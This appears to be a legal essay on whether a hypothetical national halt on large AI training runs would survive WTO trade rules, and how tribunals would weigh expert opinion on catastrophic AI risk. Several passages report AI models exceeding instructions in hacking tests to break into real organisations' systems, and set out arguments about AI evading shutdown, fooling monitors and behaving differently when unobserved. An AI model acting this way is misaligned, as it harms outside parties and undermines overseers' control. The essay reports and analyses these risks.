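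The asbestos ruling left open how closely a tribunal should examine a government's science in cases outside the SPS Agreement. Suresh (2023), in *Re-Calibrating the Standard of Review of Scientific Evidence in WTO Dispute Settlement*, observes that the Appellate Body gave no specific test for evidence under Article XX(b). The Panel had declined to bring in the SPS Agreement's more detailed principles and instead repeatedly asked what an official responsible for public health might reasonably conclude. That approach is fairly deferential and resembles the one the Appellate Body took in 2008.

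Suresh also notes that negotiators rejected an American proposal to require scientific evidence in the analysis under Article XX(b). Some lawyers infer that a government may use scientific expertise to justify a measure but does not have to. Relying on this inference would be risky, because the asbestos Panel looked for "sufficient scientific evidence" of a risk.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules about the characteristics of products or how they are made. It treats available scientific information as one consideration in assessing risk, but does not require a formal investigation. In a TBT case about which fish traders may call sardines, a Panel examined the facts afresh, though no scientific evidence was at issue. Suresh would extend the SPS standard to TBT cases. No tribunal has to accept this proposal, but it is sensible, because without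 it the same minority opinion could receive deference in a case about food and none in a case about machinery.

The EU's restrictions on palm oil are a more recent test. When existing farmland is used to grow crops for fuel, farmers may clear forests elsewhere to grow food. Researchers cannot observe this indirect effect, so they estimate it with models. The EU's measures, listed in the WTO's *European Union*, included a 7% limit on the share of biofuels made from food and feed crops. They also phased out biofuels with a high risk of causing this deforestation, which in practice affected palm oil.

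Malaysia and Indonesia each brought a case, and WTO panels ruled on them in 2024 and 2025. Both panels accepted that the EU may restrict a fuel because of this risk, but found that it had discriminated. The EU had not conducted a timely review of the data that determined which crops counted as high-risk, and its scheme for certifying low-risk producers was flawed. A government can therefore act on a danger that it knows only from models, but it must keep its data up to date and give exporters a workable way to show that they do not cause the harm.

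### State A's halt

No government had brought a WTO dispute about an AI measure when the WTO Secretariat published its study of AI and trade, *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), so the rules can only be applied to a hypothetical case. Suppose that a country, State A, fears that very powerful AI systems could kill large numbers of people and adopts a training halt with three parts.

- **Part (a)** suspends the training of any AI model on its territory that would use more than 10^26 operations, meaning the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training.
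- **Part (b)** bars anyone from supplying services in State A from a model that a developer trained above that threshold abroad after a set date.
- **Part (c)** restricts imports of the specialised chips used for such training.

The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. State A would have to explain why the amount of computing is a good proxy for danger, which is a question about the merits of the halt.

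### Part (a): stopping training at home

Part (a) alone might not breach any trade rule. The WTO treaties mostly limit what a government may do to foreign goods, services and suppliers. If State A orders both its own companies and foreign companies on its territory to stop training large models, it restricts an activity without restricting trade.

A complainant's best argument would concern a foreign cloud company with a data centre in State A. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services that a foreign company supplies through a local branch. If State A has promised foreign companies access to its data processing market, the company's government could argue that a ban on the largest jobs breaks that promise. State A would answer that the market access rule prohibits limits on the number of suppliers or the total amount of computing they may sell, and that the ban imposes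 neither because companies could still sell any number of smaller jobs. State A's position seems stronger, though no tribunal has decided the question.

State A could also face an unusual claim under Article XXIII:1(b) of the GATT, which lets a government complain that a measure has deprived it of a benefit it could legitimately expect, even if the measure breaks no rule. In the asbestos case, the European side argued that such claims should not apply to health measures, but the Appellate Body found no such exclusion in the text. A chip-exporting country might argue that State A agreed to charge no tariff on chips and then destroyed the demand for them.

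The Appellate Body called this remedy exceptional and counted 14 cases up to 2001 in which tribunals had considered a claim of this kind. Six of those claims succeeded. Canada's claim failed before the Panel. A government that loses on this ground must negotiate a satisfactory adjustment, such as compensation, but does not have to withdraw its measure.

### Part (b): barring services from foreign models

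Part (b) would be much easier to challenge, because it stops foreign companies from selling to customers in State A. If a customer there sends questions over the internet to a model in another country, this counts as cross-border supply under the GATS.

The complainant must first show that State A made a relevant commitment. Under the GATS, a government must give foreign suppliers market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers only in the sectors listed in its schedule, subject to any limits stated there. The WTO Secretariat considers developing and implementing AI to be, at its core, a computer service. Of the 141 schedules, 84 contain commitments on computer services, and 53 of those cover the whole sector. About two thirds of the commitments across the sector's branches put no sector-specific limit on cross-border supply. The lawfulness of part (b) may therefore depend on commitments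 State A made years before such models existed.

It is also debatable which sector an AI system belongs to. One that teaches mathematics might supply an education service, and one that reads X-rays might supply a health service. Governments have promised less in those sectors, so State A might have to allow a general chatbot but not a medical system built on the same model.

If State A did make a commitment, the complainant would probably argue that part (b) denies market access. The closest precedent is the 2005 ruling on Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body read the US commitment on recreational services as covering gambling, although the United States said it had never meant to open that market. The Appellate Body also held that a complete ban on supplying a service remotely amounts to a quota of zero. State A could reply that it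 has not banned AI services in general, since models below the threshold may still compete. But the gambling ruling also covered a ban on only part of a listed service, so this reply may not help much.

A claim of unequal treatment would depend on how the halt applied to State A's own companies. If parts (a) and (b) start on the same date, those companies cannot offer new models above the threshold either. If State A barred foreign models trained in the previous year but let its own companies keep selling theirs, it would be protecting them from competition. A separate duty not to discriminate between foreign countries applies even in sectors where State A has made no commitment, so an exemption for friendly countries could breach it.

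State A's main defence would be Article XIV(b) of the GATS, which allows measures necessary to protect life or health in the same words as the GATT exception and has a similar chapeau. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body used its rulings on the GATT exceptions to interpret Article XIV, so paragraph 178 of the asbestos ruling would probably apply to services too. State A could still lose under the chapeau, as the United States did in that case. The Appellate Body accepted that the American ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

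### Is an AI model a good or a service?

This analysis of part (b) assumes that a model supplies a service, but a model is also a file of numbers that a customer can download and keep. WTO members have argued since 1998 over whether software delivered over the internet is a good or a service. The Secretariat has reported that the question remained open and that members had not discussed it for AI specifically.

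The answer matters because the two treaties impose different duties.

| | If the model is a service | If the model is a good |
|---|---|---|
| Main treaties | GATS | GATT and possibly the TBT Agreement |
| When a ban needs justifying | Mainly where State A has listed the sector | For imports in general, whether or not State A made a specific promise |
| Health defence | GATS Article XIV(b) | GATT Article XX(b) |
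| Drafts of new rules | No duty like the TBT Agreement's to notify them | State A must notify drafts of technical regulations that may significantly affect trade |

State A would usually prefer its halt to be treated as a measure affecting services. Of the 141 GATS schedules, 57 contain no commitment on computer services, and a government with such a schedule would have considerable freedom under the GATS, but not if a tribunal treated the model as an imported good.

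Scholars have mostly examined the question through the EU's AI Act, which Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, describes as comprehensive and risk-based. The Act is the closest existing law to part (b) because it prohibits some AI practices outright. But those prohibitions cover what people do with AI, while State A would ban a model because of how much computing was used to train it.

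*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) tests the EU AI Act's prohibitions under both the GATS and the TBT Agreement and finds potential conflicts with each. Fang (2025), in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, examines the same prohibitions under the GATS rules on services. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, starts with trade in goods, where the committee overseeing the TBT Agreement already discusses rules on digital products. Azevedo (2025) considers whether the TBT Agreement's duties on transparency and international standards could reduce differences between national AI laws.

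Governments have acted as though the goods rules apply to AI at least partly. From March 2022 to June 2023, the TBT committee discussed a concern about the draft AI Act, including what counted as an "AI system" and whether regulators could demand to see source code. But the Act also covers AI built into physical products such as toys, so these discussions do not settle whether the goods rules apply to a model on its own.

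A tribunal could apply both the GATT and the GATS, since the Appellate Body accepted in earlier disputes that one measure can fall under both if it affects both goods and services. The services rules seem to fit part (b) better, because State A bars the supply of services and the customer usually never receives the model. A ban on importing the model file itself would be harder to classify.

### Part (c): restricting chips

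Chips are goods, so Article XI of the GATT applies to them. It prohibits bans and quotas on imports, with narrow exceptions, and permits only duties, taxes and other charges. A complainant would mainly have to show that State A restricts the chips at its border. It would not need to prove that State A favours its own producers or that trade has fallen.

State A could improve its position by copying the French decree, which banned making and selling asbestos as well as importing it. The asbestos Panel examined the ban under Article III:4, the rule against treating imported goods worse than like domestic ones, and saw no need to consider Article XI. If State A restricted the sale of all such chips, domestic or imported, a complainant might have to prove discrimination. But State A would have trouble showing that the restricted chips differ from permitted ones, because a chip that trains a model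 can also forecast the weather, whereas asbestos fibres are dangerous in themselves.

The same fact makes the necessity defence harder. A complainant would propose that State A admit the chips and enforce part (a), or license buyers who agree to inspections. France could reject controlled use because nobody could supervise every builder and amateur. A training run above the threshold needs a large data centre, which is easier for inspectors to find and visit. State A would need evidence that inspections would miss illegal training, for example because a company could spread it over several sites.

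Part (c) might also be a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement, depending on how State A writes it. The Appellate Body found that the French decree was a technical regulation because it required products in general to contain no asbestos, but suggested that a ban on the raw fibres alone might not have been one. A plain ban on importing certain chips may likewise fall outside the agreement, but it would cover a rule requiring every chip to contain a device that reports the chip's use.

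State A might prefer its rule to fall under the TBT Agreement. Under Article 2.2 of that agreement, the complainant has to prove that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, whereas under Article XX(b) of the GATT the defending government has to justify its measure. But the TBT Agreement would also require State A to consider relevant international standards and to drop or change its rule if the circumstances behind it changed. A complainant can usually bring claims under both treaties.

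### The security exceptions

State A might prefer to avoid the scientific argument by calling its halt a matter of national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS has a similar clause. Neither article mentions scientific evidence or the balance of expert opinion.

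The exceptions are narrower than this wording suggests. They cover action relating to nuclear materials or to certain supplies for military establishments, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A further clause covers obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. The United States has long maintained that each government judges for itself whether it meets these conditions. In 2019, however, a Panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found one and ruled for Russia. In 2022 other Panels found no such emergency behind American tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States appealed those reports to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

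A fear that AI research could end in disaster does not fit these categories well. The 2019 Panel associated an emergency in international relations with armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis between states. A possible laboratory accident is none of these, even if it could kill many people. State A would have a better case if it feared that a hostile country was about to use such a model as a weapon, or if the UN Security Council ordered the halt. An ordinary treaty on AI would not satisfy the clause on the UN Charter.

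Some parts of the halt might still qualify. If State A restricts imports of chips for a foreign army's data centre on its territory, it can cite the clause on military supplies. But the halt also covers civilian laboratories, and for those State A would have to rely on the health exceptions, and therefore on its experts.

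## Expert opinion on catastrophic risk from AI: who holds it and on what evidence

State A's experts would have to explain what they fear, how likely they think it is, and why. A government challenging the halt would probably call theirs a minority view, but whether it is one depends on which claim the government means. A researcher may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking it likely, or think it likely without wanting governments to stop the training of larger models.

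### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known figures come from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in January 2024. They wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15% (2,778 people) replied. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high numbers.

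So at least half of these researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and fewer put it at 10% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on another question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, assuming that AI outperforms people at every task.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That share is surprisingly small if half the field puts the risk of something worse at 5%. Perhaps some researchers who give a probability of 5% would not agree that AI could cause such a catastrophe. Limiting the question to this century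 may also have lowered the share. Druzin and colleagues conclude that scientists have no consensus on the exact probability but generally agree that it is above zero. They add that most experts who warn of the danger do not claim it is high.

A 15% response rate could bias the results, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. A public event at Harvard on AI and extinction suggests how strong self-selection can be. Before the event, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Self-selection explains only part of the gap between this estimate and the survey's, because the audience were not a sample of AI researchers and the organisers had changed the wording slightly.

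### The 2025 expert panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, smaller survey that questioned experts in more depth. It was a Delphi study, run in autumn 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The organisers could calculate a response rate only for the 826 people they had invited directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 (20%) took part.

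The experts estimated the probability of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk by 2030. If governments and companies took no new precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% on average for dangerous AI capabilities and about 17% for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. With "pragmatic" precautions, these estimates fell to 12% and 9%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

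These numbers are much higher than the 2023 median even though they cover only five years, but they are for a milder kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger death tolls by 2030, such as 800 million, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%.

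The panel was also less representative than its size suggests. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own specialism, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may worry more than the wider field, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

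Even on this panel, extinction was not everyone's main concern. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of answers from AI researchers and reports that their concerns were mostly more immediate and social than extinction. An open question mainly measures what comes to mind, though, so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still mention job losses first.

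Experts' concern about catastrophe also seems to be related to their familiarity with AI safety. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who knew least about the subject were also the least concerned. Worried experts can take this as a sign that their colleagues have not studied the arguments, but the same pattern would appear if people who find the arguments weak don't spend time on them. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help separate these explanations, and the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel for repeated surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

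### How many want training to stop

Support for a halt is much harder to measure. In the 2023 survey, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which precautions governments should take. The remaining evidence comes from public statements, which show who supports a demand but not what share of the field does.

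Some of these statements call for very little. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could agree with that and still let training continue. An open letter in March of that year called for a six-month pause in training, but none followed.

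The strongest demand with wide support appears in the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. They say the prohibition should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

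According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people had signed the warning about superintelligence, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The list also includes non-scientists such as Prince Harry, so its length is a poor measure of scientific opinion, and the signatures of Hinton and Bengio are much better evidence of it.

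The consensus condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. A scientist can sign without believing that a catastrophe is likely, as long as they think nobody has yet shown how to avoid one. The condition would also be very hard to meet, since a modest number of respected dissenters could prevent a broad consensus indefinitely. The prohibition covers superintelligence, whereas State A's halt would also stop training runs that might produce far less capable systems, so a signatory need not support the halt.

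Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for something weaker. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress deliberately, but did not say when anyone should use those tools. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

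Some of them have since gone further. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, and other major developers backed the call (White, 2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The AI researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. She adds that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon.

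The evidence suggests that most AI researchers do not rule out a catastrophe, and that a large minority think the chance is at least one in ten. Support for slowing down has grown within the industry. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers would support a halt on training above a fixed amount of computing, and the number could be small.

### Who believes it and who does not

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. They now disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10–20% for Hinton and less than 0.01% for LeCun. It also lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligent system, at 99.9%. The list is second-hand and relies partly on PauseAI, a group that campaigns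 for a halt, but it is not disputed that expert estimates vary widely.

The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Amodei's 10–25% is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

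The rest of the disagreement is substantive. Hinton and Bengio worry about systems that are more intelligent than people and pursue goals of their own. Gaining control and avoiding shutdown would help such a system with almost any goal, and nobody knows how to give it goals that are reliably harmless. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which he says people have because of how they evolved. He also thinks that language models are too limited to reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft.

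The point about AI's limits has lost some force. One OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* mentions superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics. The comparison with aircraft matters more to the disagreement. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the failures and can correct the design. Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that leaves no chance for correction, while LeCun expects smaller failures to give enough warning.

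Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes other critics' view that speculation about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This is an argument about priorities, and someone could accept it and still believe that the risk of extinction is 5%.

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report. According to Saeri and colleagues, the threats it catalogues range from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. The report therefore treats loss of control as a subject for scientific assessment, but listing it does not show how many of the contributors think it is likely.

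### What models have done in tests

Some of the evidence is observed behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

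Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of these cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth later. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

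Neither result measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The rate of nine in 43 is high, but it comes from a single exercise that asked the model to hack. Most of the 481 million transcripts that yielded only four cases probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system.

People also disagree about what the incidents mean. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as resulting from the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises this criticism, one of several by Nathan Calvin. The explanation is reasonable for a model that believed its targets were simulated. It fits the British runs less well, because the testers there had connected the model on purpose.

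These tests show that current models sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that harm outsiders, but not that a model would try to seize control of anything or could kill people if it did.

### The argument about future systems

Researchers rely on theory to extrapolate from these incidents to a catastrophe. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its goals, so they cannot be sure what it will pursue in a new situation. If a future model has a harmful goal and is more capable than the people supervising it, they may not notice in time or be able to switch it off. Druzin and colleagues use "the alignment problem" for the difficulty of giving AI the right goals and "the control problem" for the difficulty of restraining it.

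This argument does not depend on current models behaving badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thinks most of today's language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. A sceptic can fairly object that this position is hard to refute, since good behaviour now does not count against it. Its supporters would be more convincing if they said which observations would change their minds.

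One step of the argument can already be tested. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could help build the next, and capabilities might grow faster than people can check them. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined how far this had gone at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers cannot easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this would keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

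METR was able to publish its main conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

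### What the probabilities add

Experts' probabilities depend on test results and theory, though they seem more exact than either. A researcher who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is making a personal judgement based on the tests and arguments. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases the way an insurer can check the chance of a house fire. The panel disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, where experience is least helpful.

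Surveys are useful for showing how common a belief is among informed people. But if a thousand researchers have read the same few arguments, their estimates are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

### An outside review that agreed and objected

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It acknowledges that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less reassuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

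METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

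A sceptic can point out that in this review, specialists who look for danger found little. Someone who fears the next generation of models can answer that limited capabilities reassure only until developers train a more capable model. The second point seems more relevant to a halt, which would apply to future training, but it still needs the theoretical argument to show that more capable models would be dangerous.

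Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Who pays the experts

Many of the people best informed about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it, which could bias them towards reassurance. Anthropic, for instance, has filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome a finding that its models were out of control. LeCun worked for more than a decade at Meta, which also develops large models.

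Employment can bias warnings too. Describing a product as dangerously powerful may advertise it, and a slowdown agreed between the leading companies could protect them from competitors. China has called the American campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Still, employees who ask for tools to slow their own industry are risking some of their income, so most of them are probably sincere. Giving up a well-paid job is clearer evidence that someone believes a claim, though it does not make the claim true. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wide public debate about extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

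Researchers outside the companies are not always independent either. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival, have paid for much of the research on extinction risk. An organisation that depends on such donors has a reason to keep finding the risk serious. University scientists such as Bengio have less money at stake, but they, like the sceptics, have reputations to defend once they have taken a public position.

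METR's independence is disputed for a different reason. In his September essay, Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators who should have permanent access to AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic for this role, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. That may be right, but METR has twice published findings that Anthropic's reports did not adequately support their conclusions, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

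Cotra, who works with METR, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. She points out that these scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Her proposal would help with every conflict of interest described here, but it depends on the companies, which hold most of the evidence and can redact it.

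## An AI training halt put through the 2008 test

No tribunal has ruled on a measure like State A's suspension of training runs above 10^26 operations, so we can only predict the outcome from cases about beef, apples, avocados and asbestos. The 2008 test was developed under the SPS Agreement, which doesn't cover AI, but a tribunal hearing State A's health defence under the GATT or the GATS could adopt it.

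Suppose State A has appointed a committee of scientists, as Europe did for hormones, and the committee has published a written assessment. The GATT does not expressly require a written assessment, but State A has to prove its own defence and would struggle to do so without one.

### Who counts as an AI expert

A tribunal would first identify the scientific basis of the halt and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. State A would name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners whose eminence is hard to dispute. The complainant would answer that they won the prize for making neural networks work, which does not make them experts on whether people can control such systems. The Appellate Body has never decided whether eminence in a neighbouring subject is enough. In 1998, however, it referred to scientists who had investigated "the particular issue at hand",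 so Bengio's work on the International AI Safety Report would probably help State A more than his Turing Award.

It is harder to say whose standards these scientists have to meet. If the relevant community is the people who study catastrophic risk from AI, most of them already take the danger seriously and would be judging their own work. If it is all machine learning researchers, most have never studied the question, and many of the best informed work for the companies State A wants to stop.

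A tribunal could consult experts from more than one field. In the dispute over Australia's apple restrictions, the Panel appointed seven experts, according to the Appellate Body's report. Five specialised in the pests and two in pest risk assessment, including the partly numerical method Australia had used. For AI, machine learning researchers could judge the experiments, and risk analysts from fields like nuclear power or aviation could judge how the committee reasoned from the experiments to a conclusion about catastrophe. The risk analysts would also be less likely to have a stake in the outcome.

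State A's own scientists do not have to be neutral, because the Appellate Body's 2008 demand for independence applied to the experts who advised the Panel. A government can rely on campaigners or company employees if their work is rigorous, although the complainant will certainly bring up their interests.

For the apples case, the Panel asked the secretariat of the international plant protection treaty and an international council of fly specialists to suggest advisers. AI has no comparable body that both sides would be sure to trust. National AI security institutes belong to governments, and one of those governments might be the complainant. Science academies from countries outside the dispute seem the best substitute.

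Candidates would then have to disclose their interests. According to the WTO report on the second hormones case, these include professional ties, active membership of groups with a declared agenda, and public statements on the issue. The Panel has to decide whether what a candidate discloses gives an objective basis for doubting their impartiality, so disclosure does not automatically exclude anyone. The Appellate Body accepted Dr Boobis's industry funding because Europe had not linked the companies to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. It accepted Dr Boisseau's statement in the French Senate because it concerned medical treatment rather than growth promotion.

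Neither excuse would help the best-known people in AI. An employee of a company that trains the largest models has a direct link to the activity in dispute. Anyone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence has taken a public position very close to the question the tribunal must answer, and Yann LeCun has done the same on the other side. METR would be a doubtful adviser if State A's committee had relied on its reviews, for the same reason that the hormones Panel should not have consulted two scientists who had helped write the rival assessment.

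State A should pass this stage. The test does not require a majority of scientists to agree, and State A's scientists have reputations about as good as any in the field.

### Do probabilities and theory count as science?

The 2008 ruling does not require legitimate science to be experimental, and in 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a risk assessment can cover matters that laboratory methods cannot quantify. No tribunal has decided whether surveys of expert opinion or arguments about future machines qualify as legitimate science.

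Tests on existing models are the easiest to defend, because other researchers can criticise the design and, if they have access to the model, repeat the test. The main weakness is secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of automated research, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. But the avocado Panel rejected Costa Rica's finding because the records behind it were incomplete, and a finding of danger that relied on redacted evidence would be open to the same objection.

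State A could order companies in its territory to show the evidence to its committee. If a company is in the complainant's territory, the complainant might not help State A get the evidence. The United States and Canada withheld their data on the hormone MGA in the first hormones case and still won.

Surveys are a legitimate scientific way to find out what experts believe, and the 2025 expert panel was a careful one. A tribunal could accept it as evidence of expert opinion and still find it poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Probabilities produced by State A's own committee would not count as evidence at all. In the apples case, the Appellate Body treated the numbers supplied by Australia's experts as part of the government's reasoning, which needed support like any other conclusion.

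The complainant would attack the theoretical argument hardest. It would say that nobody has seen an AI system take control of anything important, and that a claim nobody can test is not science. This objection goes too far, because the palm oil panels accepted a danger that researchers know only from models, and the asbestos experts used a model to estimate the risk at low exposures. But those researchers had a lot of data to put into their models, whereas the argument about AI is mostly verbal.

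The committee could make the argument more testable by drawing predictions from it. For example, if training produces hidden goals, models might behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, and more capable models might be better at concealing this behavior. Researchers can look for both in existing models. The committee should also say beforehand which results would make it less worried. A tribunal would find it much harder to dismiss a theory if its supporters had put it to tests it could fail.

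A tribunal would probably accept the tests, the surveys for a limited purpose, and the theory as a reason to think the test results extend to larger models. It would be less likely to accept a halt supported only by theory.

### Evidence about the training that State A halts

Europe lost in 1998 because its studies showed that hormones could cause cancer but did not address residues in meat. The Appellate Body made the same point in the dispute over Japan's apple restrictions, saying that an abstract reference to the "risk of cancer" has no significance, while the "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes" does. "The risk of extinction from AI" is much closer to the abstract reference. State A has to assess the risk from training runs above 10^26 operations, but the survey that produced the best-known figures asked only about future AI advances in general, so some respondents may have been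 thinking of systems that nobody yet knows how to build.

Parts of the 2008 ruling would help State A. Because one contributing cause is enough, State A could treat large training runs as one contributor to the danger, alongside better algorithms and careless deployment. It would not have to wait for somebody to train a lethal model, just as Europe did not have to test the meat on people. The Appellate Body also said that an assessment should take account of the methodological difficulties a particular risk presents, though assessors must still examine whether there is a connection at all.

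State A's case is most vulnerable on extrapolation. The textile workers in the asbestos case had inhaled the same fibre as the builders and developed cancer, the same harm feared for the builders. State A would extrapolate from models that developers trained by similar methods and that have so far broken into other people's computers, a less serious harm than the one a halt is meant to prevent. The break-ins would still be a reason to worry, but the experts would need a good account of how such behaviour could lead to the more serious harm.

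### A chain of three judgements

Suppose the committee estimates the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years if training continues. It divides the problem into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The figures are invented for illustration.

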